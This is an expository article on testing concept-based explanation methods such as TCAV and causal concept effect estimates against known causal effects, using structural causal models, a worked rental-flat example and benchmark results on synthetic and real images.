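# Testing concept-based explanations against known causal effects

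## What it means for a concept to affect a model

Most of the machine-learning models that now sort medical images, job applications and product reviews are too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainability research tries to state in understandable terms why a model produced a given output. A concept-based explanation does this by giving a number for how much a concept affects the model's output. A concept is a property that people can name, such as an applicant's gender, the quality of the food in a review or the presence of a dog in a photograph. The explained model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and an explanation method is the procedure that produces the number.

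Such a number can be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, a method may return a value near zero for gender when the hiring model depends on gender a good deal. The obvious check is to change the concept, leave the rest alone and see whether the model's output changes. That is hard to do for most concepts, and defining "leave the rest alone" precisely requires some causal vocabulary.

### Concepts, pixels and words

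Many explanation methods assign importance to the raw parts of an input, such as pixels in an image or words in a text. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with a concept-based one in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They trained a classifier to label photographs of celebrities as young or old, then applied Grad-CAM, a common technique that colours the regions of an image most indicative of the chosen class. Grad-CAM highlighted one man's chin and the area around one woman's eyes, but the highlighted image doesn't show what it was about the chin that mattered.

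The concept-based question was whether the classifier would still label the man young if his hair were grey. An image generator made his hair grey in the photograph, and the label changed to old. Adding glasses did not change the label for either person. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same complaint about pixel methods, that people want to know whether a concept mattered and which of two concepts mattered more, but scores for individual pixels don't show either. The same problem arises with text. A diner who writes that the soup arrived cold has commented on the food, and perhaps on the service, without using either word, so highlighting "cold" doesn't show which of the two affected the model's output.

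Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, one of the field's standard tools, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The method takes examples of a concept, finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates them from other examples, and measures whether the output for a class rises along that direction. The concept need not have played any part in the model's training.

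An explanation can also be local, concerning one input such as the man with the grey hair, or global, concerning a whole class or dataset. Across the photographs that the classifier had labelled young and that showed no grey hair, Bjøru and colleagues estimated the probability that grey hair would flip the label at 0.318, against 0.002 for glasses. The grey-hair figure averages over a large difference between men (0.580) and women (0.181). They add that their generator drew grey hair rather badly, which may account for part of the result.

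### A causal model with three concepts

Grey hair and wrinkles usually come with age. To separate the influences of these three concepts, one has to write down how they arise. A structural causal model (SCM) does this with one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the equation leaves out. Such models are useful because the values of the noise terms determine the value of every other variable, a property Judea Pearl (2013) stresses in *Structural counterfactuals*.

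One example uses advertisements for rented flats in an invented town. Location L is 1 for a central flat and 0 for a suburban one, S is the size in square metres, and R is the monthly rent in euros.

L = U₁

S = 80 − 20·L + U₂

R = 200 + 400·L + 10·S + U₃

The advertisement is another variable, X = g(L, S, R, U₄), where U₄ covers the landlord's style and anything else that shapes the wording. U₁ is 0 or 1, U₂ is 0 or 20, and U₃ is −100 or +100, with both values equally likely in each case and each variable independent of the others. The equations, these distributions and the writing step g make up the data-generating process.

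Location affects both size and rent, so it is a confounder, and size and rent would correlate even if size had no effect on rent. Size is also a mediator between location and rent. Being central directly adds 400 euros to a flat's rent, but central flats are also 20 square metres smaller, which lowers their rent by 200 euros.

An intervention, written do(S = 60), replaces the equation for size with the constant 60 and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that a flat has 60 square metres. Anyone who sees that size in an advertisement can infer that the flat is central, since no suburban flat in this town is so small. But if a landlord puts up a wall that cuts an 80-square-metre flat to 60, the flat's location stays the same.

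Explanations go wrong when they treat an observed association between a concept and a model's output as the effect of intervening on that concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a set of street photographs in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8. The classifier can recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so editing out the cars barely changes its output for "bicycle". Many explanation methods will still name cars as a reason for the classification. Goyal and colleagues consider global methods much more prone to this error, because they summarise a whole dataset, including its correlations.

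### The same flat in another place

An intervention on its own describes a population, for example what flats would be like if all of them were central. Explaining a single output requires a counterfactual about one case, such as how this advertisement would have read if the flat had been central. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) ranks observation, intervention and counterfactual as increasingly difficult tasks, each needing data or assumptions beyond those of the task before. In the usual approach to counterfactuals, the actual and altered worlds share the same background conditions, which here means the same noise.

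Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. Suppose the advertisement describes a suburban flat of 100 square metres at 1,100 euros.

1. Abduction recovers the noise from what one has observed. The size equation gives U₂ = 100 − 80 = 20, and the rent equation gives U₃ = 1,100 − 200 − 1,000 = −100. This is a somewhat large flat with a somewhat lenient landlord.
2. Action changes the concept by replacing the equation for location with L = 1.
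3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream with the old noise. The size becomes 80 − 20 + 20 = 80, and the rent becomes 200 + 400 + 800 − 100 = 1,300.

The counterfactual input is the advertisement that g produces from these new values and the original U₄, so it also keeps the landlord's writing style.

In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht warn that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the specifics of the structural causal model, including exactly how the noise enters its equations. Data cannot determine those specifics. For a photograph of one young woman, Bjøru and colleagues examined the probability that their classifier would have labelled her old had she been old. They kept the causal graph and the data fixed and considered every set of equations compatible with both. The probability ranged from 0.121 to 0.138. The range is narrow,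 but reducing it to a single number requires knowing the equations.

### Average and individual effects

Suppose a rental website trains a classifier f that takes an advertisement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the flat's chance of being rented within a week. The score starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.3 if the flat is central and by 0.1 if it has at least 70 square metres, and it falls by 0.2 if the rent exceeds 1,250 euros. The advertisement's wording does not otherwise affect the score.

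Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as the difference between two averages of the model's output. For a change of concept C from c to c′,

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is the average over the data-generating process. Medical statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept in the role of the drug. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, work mainly with the version for a single input x, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

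ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x),

where u is the noise that produced x. If the noise settles every detail of the input, as it does here, the average has only one case in it, and the ICaCE is simply the score of the counterfactual minus the score of the original. For a model that sorts inputs into several classes, both effects are lists with one entry per class.

The invented town has four equally common kinds of suburban flat. Moving each of them to the centre by the three steps gives these results:

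| Suburban flat | Score | Its central counterfactual | Score | ICaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m², €900 | 0.6 | 60 m², €1,100 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 80 m², €1,100 | 0.6 | 60 m², €1,300 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 100 m², €1,100 | 0.6 | 80 m², €1,300 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 100 m², €1,300 | 0.4 | 80 m², €1,500 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

The CaCE of location is the mean of the last column, +0.15. It summarizes the classifier reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the second flat, whose score would not change. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual effect as their main measure because they think the practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input.

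A confounder can distort the estimated effect of rent. Setting the rent to 1,300 instead of 1,100 euros lowers every flat's score by 0.2, so the CaCE is −0.20. An analyst who only has existing advertisements might compare the average score of flats that cost 1,300 euros (0.57) with that of flats that cost 1,100 (0.67) and report −0.10. Two thirds of the more expensive flats are central, against one third of the cheaper ones, so the bonus for central flats offsets half of the rent penalty in the averages. Goyal and colleagues use this comparison, called ConExp (for conditional expectation), as a baseline that a causal method should beat.

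### Total and direct effects

The +0.15 for location is the total effect. It includes the consequences of the mediators changing, as the flat becomes smaller and more expensive. The direct effect is the change in score when only the location in the advertisement changes and size and rent stay the same. It is +0.30 for every flat.

Direct and total effects are both legitimate, and they answer different questions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives an example of a lawsuit over hiring discrimination. Gender may influence an applicant's qualifications, which in turn influence hiring, but the court wants to know about the direct effect, that is, whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of the other sex and everything else had been the same. Someone who wants to know how women as a group fare under a hiring model needs the total effect.

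With M for the mediators and m for a fixed setting of them, the definitions applied to a model's output are:

Total effect = E[f | do(C = c′)] − E[f | do(C = c)]

Controlled direct effect = E[f | do(C = c′, M = m)] − E[f | do(C = c, M = m)]

Natural direct effect = E[f | do(C = c′), M as it would be under c] − E[f | do(C = c)]

The controlled direct effect is measured with the mediators fixed at the same level for everyone, whereas the natural direct effect leaves each individual's mediators where they would have been without the change. The two are equal in the flat example because the classifier just adds up its bonuses and penalties. They differ in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The untreated patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without it, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin is instead fixed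 at some positive dose, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is not zero.

The formula for CaCE looks the same for direct and total effects, so it is easy to miss which one is being measured. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single concept and leave all the others as they are, so they measure a direct effect. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) lets the change run through the SCM to every downstream concept, so it measures a total effect. For the location of a flat, the direct effect is 0.30 and the total effect is 0.15.

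The gap also appears with a trained classifier. Bjøru and colleagues used photographs of young women without makeup whom a second classifier had labelled unattractive, and estimated the probability that adding makeup would flip the label. It was 0.410 when their causal model let makeup alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when they treated all concepts as independent.

A total effect depends on both the model and the data-generating process. If the premium for central flats in the invented town were 200 euros instead of 400, the CaCE of location would be 0.25, even with the same classifier. Goyal and colleagues show this dependence in their notation by giving every average a subscript for the process that generates the images.

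### The label, the model and the estimate

The effects described so far do not depend on whether the classifier is accurate. Suppose tenants in this town do not care whether a flat is central in itself. A flat's real chance of finding a tenant within a week is 0.8, minus 0.1 if it is smaller than 70 square metres and minus 0.3 if the rent exceeds 1,250 euros. Moving a flat to the centre then lowers its real chance by 0.20 on average, because the flat gets smaller and its rent often rises above 1,250 euros, but the classifier's score goes up by 0.15. Perhaps its developers collected the training advertisements in September, when students fill the centre, and the classifier learned to score central flats higher, which is right only at that time of year.

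The example now involves three numbers: the effect of location on the true label (whether the flat finds a tenant), which is −0.20; its effect on the explained model's output, which is +0.15; and an explanation method's estimate of the effect on the output. An estimate of −0.18 would be close to the effect on the label but have the wrong sign for the effect on the output. A landlord choosing where to buy needs the effect on the label, while anyone who wants to know what the classifier does needs the effect on its output, including the spurious September bonus. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the effect on the output. Toker and colleagues state explicitly that faithfulness is relative to the explained model, whether that model has learned real causes or accidental correlations.

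A faithful explanation of a bad model looks like a bad explanation, so it is easy to confuse a concept's effect on the model with its effect on the true label. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it agrees with what they already expect, and that selecting explanations on that basis introduces bias. Their framework separates the true attribute from the model's prediction of it, and the photograph of the young woman shows why. In the counterfactual she is old by construction, so the true label has changed, but under their chosen equations the classifier would call her old with a probability of only 0.121. (Across all the photographs of young people that it had labelled young, the probability was 0.972.) Abraham and colleagues also define two effects for their data, one computed from people's ratings of each text and one from the model's outputs.

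### The missing input

In medicine, a treatment's effect on an individual cannot be measured, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Pearl gives the example that no experiment can measure the share of patients who recovered under treatment and would not have recovered without it.

Half of this difficulty disappears when the thing being studied is a model. We can run the model on any input as often as we like, and we can inspect how it gets from input to output more fully than we can inspect a patient's body. But we still lack the second input. For a photograph of a male doctor and a model that recognises doctors, Goyal and colleagues describe the ideal intervention as the same picture with a woman in his place, dressed and positioned as he was. No such photograph exists, and the photographs of women doctors in a hospital's archive differ from this one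 in many other ways, some of which will be correlated with gender.

The usual statistical remedy for confounding is to adjust for the common causes, which requires knowing and measuring them. Goyal and colleagues doubt this can be done for natural images. Holding the pixels constant doesn't work either, because changing the concept changes the pixels.

The obstacle goes away if the experimenter wrote the equations that generate the data and recorded the noise. The experimenter can then run the three steps exactly, produce the missing input and feed both versions to the model. The difference between the two outputs is the ICaCE, and its average over many such pairs is the CaCE. Explanation methods can be scored against either. Goyal and colleagues did this by changing red bars to green in drawings they had generated. Toker and colleagues recomputed the concepts behind a CV and had a language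 model write the CV again from them. Abraham and colleagues instead had people edit real restaurant reviews. This keeps the language natural, but the equations behind it are unknown, so each edited review is the editor's best guess at the counterfactual.

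## Images with a planted colour or object

An experimenter who adds a concept to an image can also remove it and see how the model responds. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, reports an early test of this kind, in which the researchers wrote captions into photographs. Goyal and colleagues later compared their own method mainly against TCAV.

### How TCAV arrives at a score

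To define the concept "striped" for TCAV, an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations of one layer, which are the numbers that layer passes to the next. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

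For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) stands for the activations that x produces in the chosen layer, and h is the remainder of the network, which turns activations into a raw score for class k. S(x) is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

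TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all images of class k).

If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9, no matter how much the step adds to the raw score for "zebra". *α-TCAV* (2026), a reformulation of the method, interprets values near 1 as a positive influence, near 0 as negative and near 0.5 as neutral.

Even a random set of images yields a direction. The original procedure therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. The result still depends on which images serve as the random ones, a choice that *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes as rather arbitrary.

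### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

The researchers captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by writing a word at the bottom of each. In the cleanest dataset the word always named the class. In the others a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it with a set probability. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should drop if the network relied on the caption rather than the picture.

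All four networks used the picture more than the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reports that the TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. Saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, did worse. Fifty people who studied them identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

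Removing the captions is an intervention, so this design has the main element of a causal test. But accuracy on caption-free pictures is a rough measure. It indicates which of two concepts a network relies on more, but doesn't give an effect size to compare with TCAV's scores. The experiment also never established that a network ignored a concept entirely, so it could not show what score TCAV gives to such a concept.

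### Red bars and green bars

Goyal and colleagues built a dataset of images that each show one bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. The network has to classify the bar's orientation, and colour is the concept under study. Because a program draws the bars, the experimenters can recolour every bar in the test set and compute the exact causal concept effect (CaCE).

When the bars' colour was independent of their orientation, the network learned to ignore colour, and TCAV also attributed no effect to it. When 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, the network still ignored colour if it had enough training data. Recolouring the bars left its output unchanged, so the CaCE was 0, but TCAV gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

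In a further series, they varied the mixture, and some of the networks did learn to use colour. The numbers below are all for the "horizontal" output. ConExp is the plain difference between the average outputs for red and green bars.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
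| 98% | 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last network's output depended heavily on colour but also on orientation, so recolouring a bar changed it by 0.585 on average, not by 1. ConExp and TCAV both suggest that colour alone determined the output.

ConExp's errors are predictable because it mostly reflects how the experimenters mixed the data. Suppose a network always recognises the orientation and never uses colour, and both orientations are equally common. In the 60/40 data, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so the network's average output for "horizontal" is 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green ones. ConExp is the difference, 0.2, even though colour has no effect. The measured value was 0.213. On the 99/1 data, the same network would get a ConExp of 0.98.

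It is also a weak opponent here. Only orientation and chance determine a bar's colour, so one could remove the confounding by comparing red with green bars within each orientation. Goyal and colleagues give the general formula for such an adjustment. Applied to the bars, with L for orientation, it is

E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = Σ E[f(X) | C = c, L = l] · P(L = l),

where the sum runs over the two orientations. With 99/1 data few bars have the unusual colour, which makes the comparison noisy, but it would still aim at the right quantity. With natural photographs, the sum would leave out some of the common causes.

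### An object pasted into a bathroom

The next images are closer to photographs. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection (COCO), pasted them into scenes from another (Miniplaces), and called the result BAM. Goyal and colleagues adopted the technique with a single object, always the same size and in the same place. The scene is the class, and the presence of the object is the concept. Since the experimenters have each scene with and without the object, they can again compute the concept's true effect.

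When two scenes looked very different, the network learned to ignore the planted object, and the object's effect was always zero. The researchers therefore chose bathrooms and showers, the pair that networks confuse most, because an extra clue helps to tell them apart. This produces a useful range of effects, but their sizes don't show how much an ordinary scene classifier depends on stray objects.

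With the object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers, its true effect on the output for "bathroom" was 0.130, while ConExp gave 0.230 and TCAV gave 0.723. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.694, while ConExp gave 0.841 and TCAV gave 1.000. Both methods' estimates were also far from the true effect on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with planted colours.

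### A learned generator in place of the real process

Most photographs come without a program that can redraw them with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) as a substitute. Its encoder compresses an image, together with its class label and concept label, into a short list of numbers called the latent code z. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and z is drawn at random from the resulting bell curves. The decoder then redraws the image from z and the two labels. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that a randomly drawn code also decodes into a plausible image. In causal terms, z stands in for the noise, and the decoder stands in for the step that turns concepts into an image.

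The decoder-only estimate, Dec-CaCE, needs no real image. It draws a random z, fixes a class label and decodes twice, once with the concept and once without. The classifier scores both generated images, and the estimate is the average difference between the two scores over many draws.

The encoder-decoder estimate, EncDec-CaCE, starts from an actual image and follows Pearl's three steps:

1. The encoder infers z from the image and its true labels.
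2. The experimenter changes the concept label and keeps z and the class label.
3. The decoder draws the counterfactual image, and the classifier scores it.

The difference from the original image's score estimates the ICaCE, and its average over all test images estimates the CaCE. Only this version can explain a single image or a chosen group, such as the images the classifier gets wrong.

Both estimates assume that the labels given to the VAE cover every important confounder. The planted data satisfy this by construction, because only the class label influences how often the colour or object appears, and the decoder receives that label. Street photographs, where weather, neighbourhood and time of day all affect whether cars and bicycles appear, would be a harder test of the method.

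The table compares the two estimates with the reference effect. The two numbers in each split are the percentages of images in each class that have the concept (horizontal bars, bathrooms or women).

| Images and concept | Split | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 99/1 | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 |
| Bars, red | 99/50 | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
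| Rooms, pasted object | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Celebrities, blond hair | 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |
| Celebrities, blond hair | 99/50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 |

The decoder-only estimate is close to the reference throughout. The encoder-decoder estimate is only about half of the effect for the 99/1 bars and rooms, and about a tenth for the 99/50 bars.

Later research on image generators suggests why. The code that the encoder infers from a red bar may itself contain the redness, since training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to reconstruct the image. The decoder can then draw a red bar even when the label is changed to green. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) reports this behaviour in generators whose images do match the label when they start from a random code. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals*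 (2021) reports the same contrast and attributes it to training for pixel-by-pixel reconstruction, which confines the code to a tiny region where the output barely changes.

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), a generator of celebrity portraits often failed to add a smile or glasses when it inferred all its latent variables from the original photograph. When it inferred only some of them, it succeeded much more often, but the portrait resembled the original less.

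A second possible reason is that the encoder-decoder method compares a real image with a generated one, so any blur the decoder adds can influence the classifier. The decoder-only method compares two generated images, which probably have the same flaws.

The shortfall also varies with the generator. An earlier version of the paper by Goyal and colleagues reported an encoder-decoder estimate of 0.566 for the 99/1 rooms, against a true effect of 0.611. In the same version, the estimate fell to 0.423 when they trained a VAE to generate the classifier's internal activations, which have fewer dimensions than the images.

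### Blond hair, and two diagnostic tests

The celebrity images in the table are real photographs from CelebA, and the classifier has to tell women from men. Goyal and colleagues selected training photographs so that, for example, 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond. These photographs have no exact counterfactuals, so the reference comes from StarGAN, an image generator known for changing hair colour realistically.

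The encoder-decoder estimate is very close to StarGAN's on the 99/1 data (0.513 against 0.523). This is weaker evidence than the results with bars, because the StarGAN figure comes from the same procedure, editing the same test photographs, so the two generators could share an error. If both made the lips redder whenever they made the hair blond, their estimates could be close and still be wrong about the effect of hair colour. The comparison does show that ConExp (0.752) and TCAV (1.000) are far from both generators' estimates.

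The VAE also gives explanations for single photographs. One classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a photograph of a woman with glasses, its predicted probability that she was a woman fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the VAE removed the glasses. For a different photograph and a classifier trained on a 60/40 split, removing the glasses lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

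For cases without a reference, Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests. The first estimates the effect of the class label on the output for that same class, which should be large if the classifier works well. The second adds a dummy concept to a random half of the images and estimates its effect, which should be close to zero. On coloured MNIST, the first test gave an average effect of 0.152 and the second gave 0.003. They put the upper limit for the first test at 0.2, presumably because turning one digit into another changes at most two of the ten class outputs by 1 each.

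Goyal and colleagues point out that failing a test suggests a substantially wrong estimate, but passing does not prove the estimate right. ConExp, for example, would pass both tests, although its estimates for the bars are badly wrong. It would pass because an accurate classifier gives a much higher output for "seven" when the image is a seven, and its average output is the same with and without a random dummy. Neither test involves a concept that is correlated with the class but distinct from it, which is the situation that calls for a causal method.

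### Whether TCAV should match CaCE

The gap between TCAV's 0.766 for the 60/40 bars and the true effect of 0.000 does not measure TCAV's error, because the two scales have different neutral points, 0.5 for TCAV and 0 for CaCE. CaCE is also the change in the output after a complete switch from one colour to the other, while TCAV counts how often a tiny step inside the network raises a score. That count ignores how much the score rises, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match. When Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV with causal effects on text, they replaced the count with the derivative itself, mapped into the range from −1 to 1.

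This defence does not apply to the 90/10 bars. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* presents the score as a measure of how important a concept is to a class, so a concept that the network ignores should score about 0.5. Colour scored 1.0, which is the largest possible error on TCAV's scale.

TCAV might still be good at ranking networks. Yang and Kim tested this with BAM by training one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes in the same images. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the objects don't help in recognising scenes. A good method should therefore rate objects as much more important to the first network than to the second, and TCAV showed the largest difference of all the methods they tried. They also trained ten scene classifiers, each on a different dataset. In the first dataset, a dog appeared in every image of one scene class,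 in the second it appeared in every image of two classes, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog generally hurt accuracy less when more classes had it, and TCAV followed this trend more closely than any other method.

Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern. Their four room classifiers have true effects of 0.130, 0.328, 0.604 and 0.694, and their TCAV scores of 0.723, 0.944, 0.988 and 1.000 follow the same order. However, ConExp also ranks them in this order. Networks tend to rely more on stronger correlations in the data, so a method that detected only the correlation would rank these networks correctly. This also weakens the result with the ten dog datasets. The 90/10 bars show whether a method detects the network's reliance or only the correlation, because there the correlation was strong and the network did not use it.

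The error may come from the concept vector. If most of the red examples are horizontal, a linear classifier can use orientation to pick them out, and the vector for "red" points partly towards "horizontal". *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues more generally that a classifier can detect a concept accurately but estimate its direction poorly, and proposes another way to compute the vector that ignores such distracting signals.

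But TCAV can also fail without confounding. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) reused the bar images, with colour and orientation independent. Their network recognised orientation perfectly, and recolouring a bar changed its output by only 0.0011 on average. TCAV nevertheless found a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. When they retrained the concept vector on resampled examples, the score for an irrelevant concept varied between 0 and 1 and was seldom near 0.5. The network still encoded colour, so the concept vector was easy to find, and even a tiny change in the output along that vector was enough to give nearly every image the same sign. Been Kim co-wrote this paper and the papers on TCAV, CaCE and BAM.

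In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain why the score must be exactly 0 or 1 at the last layers of two common image networks. Only averaging and a linear function follow these layers, so the gradient is the same for every image, and so is the sign of S(x).

Schrouff and colleagues replace the count with an average that takes size into account. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) starts from the activations a′ of an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the sensitivity on the straight path to the actual image:

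ICS(x) = (a(x) − a′) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a(x) − a′)) · v dt,

where h now returns a probability. For the network that recognises orientation, ICS gave colour a score near zero and orientation about +0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. On BAM, too, it separated relevant from irrelevant concepts more reliably than the original score, at least in the deeper layers.

The size of an ICS score is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline. For the concept "dog" in the last layer of one network, the difference between the object classifier and the scene classifier was 0.75 with one baseline, 0.17 with a black image and 0.05 with a third. Both datasets were also balanced, so the experiments do not show whether ICS would have handled the 90/10 bars. Schrouff and colleagues list confounding among the problems ICS inherits from TCAV.

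*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different revision that comes closer to an intervention. The method takes a step of fixed length along the concept vector and records how much the output changes. To test it, the researchers planted textures on pictures of clothes, gradually blended one texture into another and measured the network's actual response. Their method correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to the texture in 64% of pairs, compared with 53% for TCAV's derivative and 50% for guessing. When the planted concept was higher contrast in microscope images, their method scored 92% and the derivative 45%. TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, so single images are a hard test for it, but the near-chance results suggest that the derivative is a poor estimate of the effect of even a small real change.

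Schrouff and colleagues state that removing a concept from a network's activations is not equivalent to estimating the concept's causal effect, because there may be no image that would produce the altered activations. Even if such an image exists, it may not show the intended change. They found images that looked identical to the originals although their activations indicated the opposite concept, and the network's prediction stayed the same.

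## Rendered scenes, medical images and learned image generators

Rendering a whole scene gives an experimenter more control than pasting an object into an image. Colour, shape, texture, position and lighting are settings of the rendering program, so the experimenter can change one and keep the rest fixed. With an image generator learned from photographs, the experimenter can't be certain that only the requested concept has changed.

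### How much the classes of Elements reveal

Elements is a dataset of simple drawings that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining Explainability* to study the concept vectors behind TCAV. Each image shows four objects. Each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures, and varies in size, brightness and position. Drawing an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D scenes. Elements has 153 classes, one for every combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". An image belongs to every class that one of its objects fits.

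These rules define exactly how the concepts determine the correct labels, but not how a trained network arrives at its labels. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it by using a large number of classes. They argue that a network must represent colour, shape and texture separately to tell striped triangles from spotted triangles, striped squares and 150 other classes. They conclude that a network with very high accuracy, such as theirs at 99.98%, uses each concept as the rules prescribe.

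This argument works fairly well when all combinations are equally common. If colour influenced the network's decision about striped triangles, the network would misclassify those of some colours, and the test images would reveal the errors. High accuracy therefore rules out any substantial effect of colour on the decisions. It doesn't rule out small effects on the raw scores, which TCAV counts the same as large ones.

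The argument is weaker when concepts are correlated. Nicolson and colleagues trained a second network on images in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores only to stripes and triangles in the first network. In the second, it also gave a high score to red. They call the score for red misleading because the second network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to use red.

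But a network that did use red would have made no mistakes either, because every red striped object in these images is a triangle. The network has to recognise the shape to classify the blue and green triangles correctly, but it could also treat red as additional evidence. TCAV's score may therefore be partly right. One could test this by drawing a red striped square, which the training data left out, and checking whether it gets a higher score for "striped triangles" than a blue striped square does. Goyal and colleagues did a similar check when they recoloured their bars.

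In Elements, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related when the two concepts were independent, and they became slightly similar when only triangles could be red. In a third version, where red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. This supports the suspicion that the vector for "red" in the bar experiments pointed partly towards "horizontal".

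TCAV's results also depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the reported influence of crosses was positive in one layer and negative in the next. For 23% of all concept-class pairs in Elements, the direction of the influence in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the others.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure effects directly instead of inferring them from accuracy. Their program renders 50 invented species of bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To find out how much the beak matters, they render the scene again without it, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and record how far the network's score for the species falls.

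Removing part of an image usually creates an image unlike any in the training data, and a network may respond to that difference instead of the missing part. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by removing random parts from birds in half of the training images, so that the network is already familiar with incomplete birds. They label each incomplete bird with every species that fits its remaining parts.

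The species determines all five parts, so certain beaks tend to come with certain tails. Removing the beak leaves the tail in place, so the measured effect is direct.

The benchmark scores three qualities of an explanation:

- Completeness is high if the explanation picks out the parts that matter and omits those that don't. One of its tests keeps only the parts that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the network still names the same species.
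- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.
- Correctness is the rank correlation between the importance that the explanation assigns to the five parts and the measured drops in the score.

The table shows some of the 24 combinations of method and network. Hesse and colleagues rescale the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, but the table gives it on its usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. The overall score is their average of the three qualities.

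| Method | Network | Completeness | Rank correlation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | −0.52 | 0.48 |

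Most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. RISE had the highest rank correlation. It hides random areas of the image and records how the output changes, which is a crude form of intervention. Its correlation on ResNet-50 was only 0.12, however, so a method that does well on one network can do badly on another.

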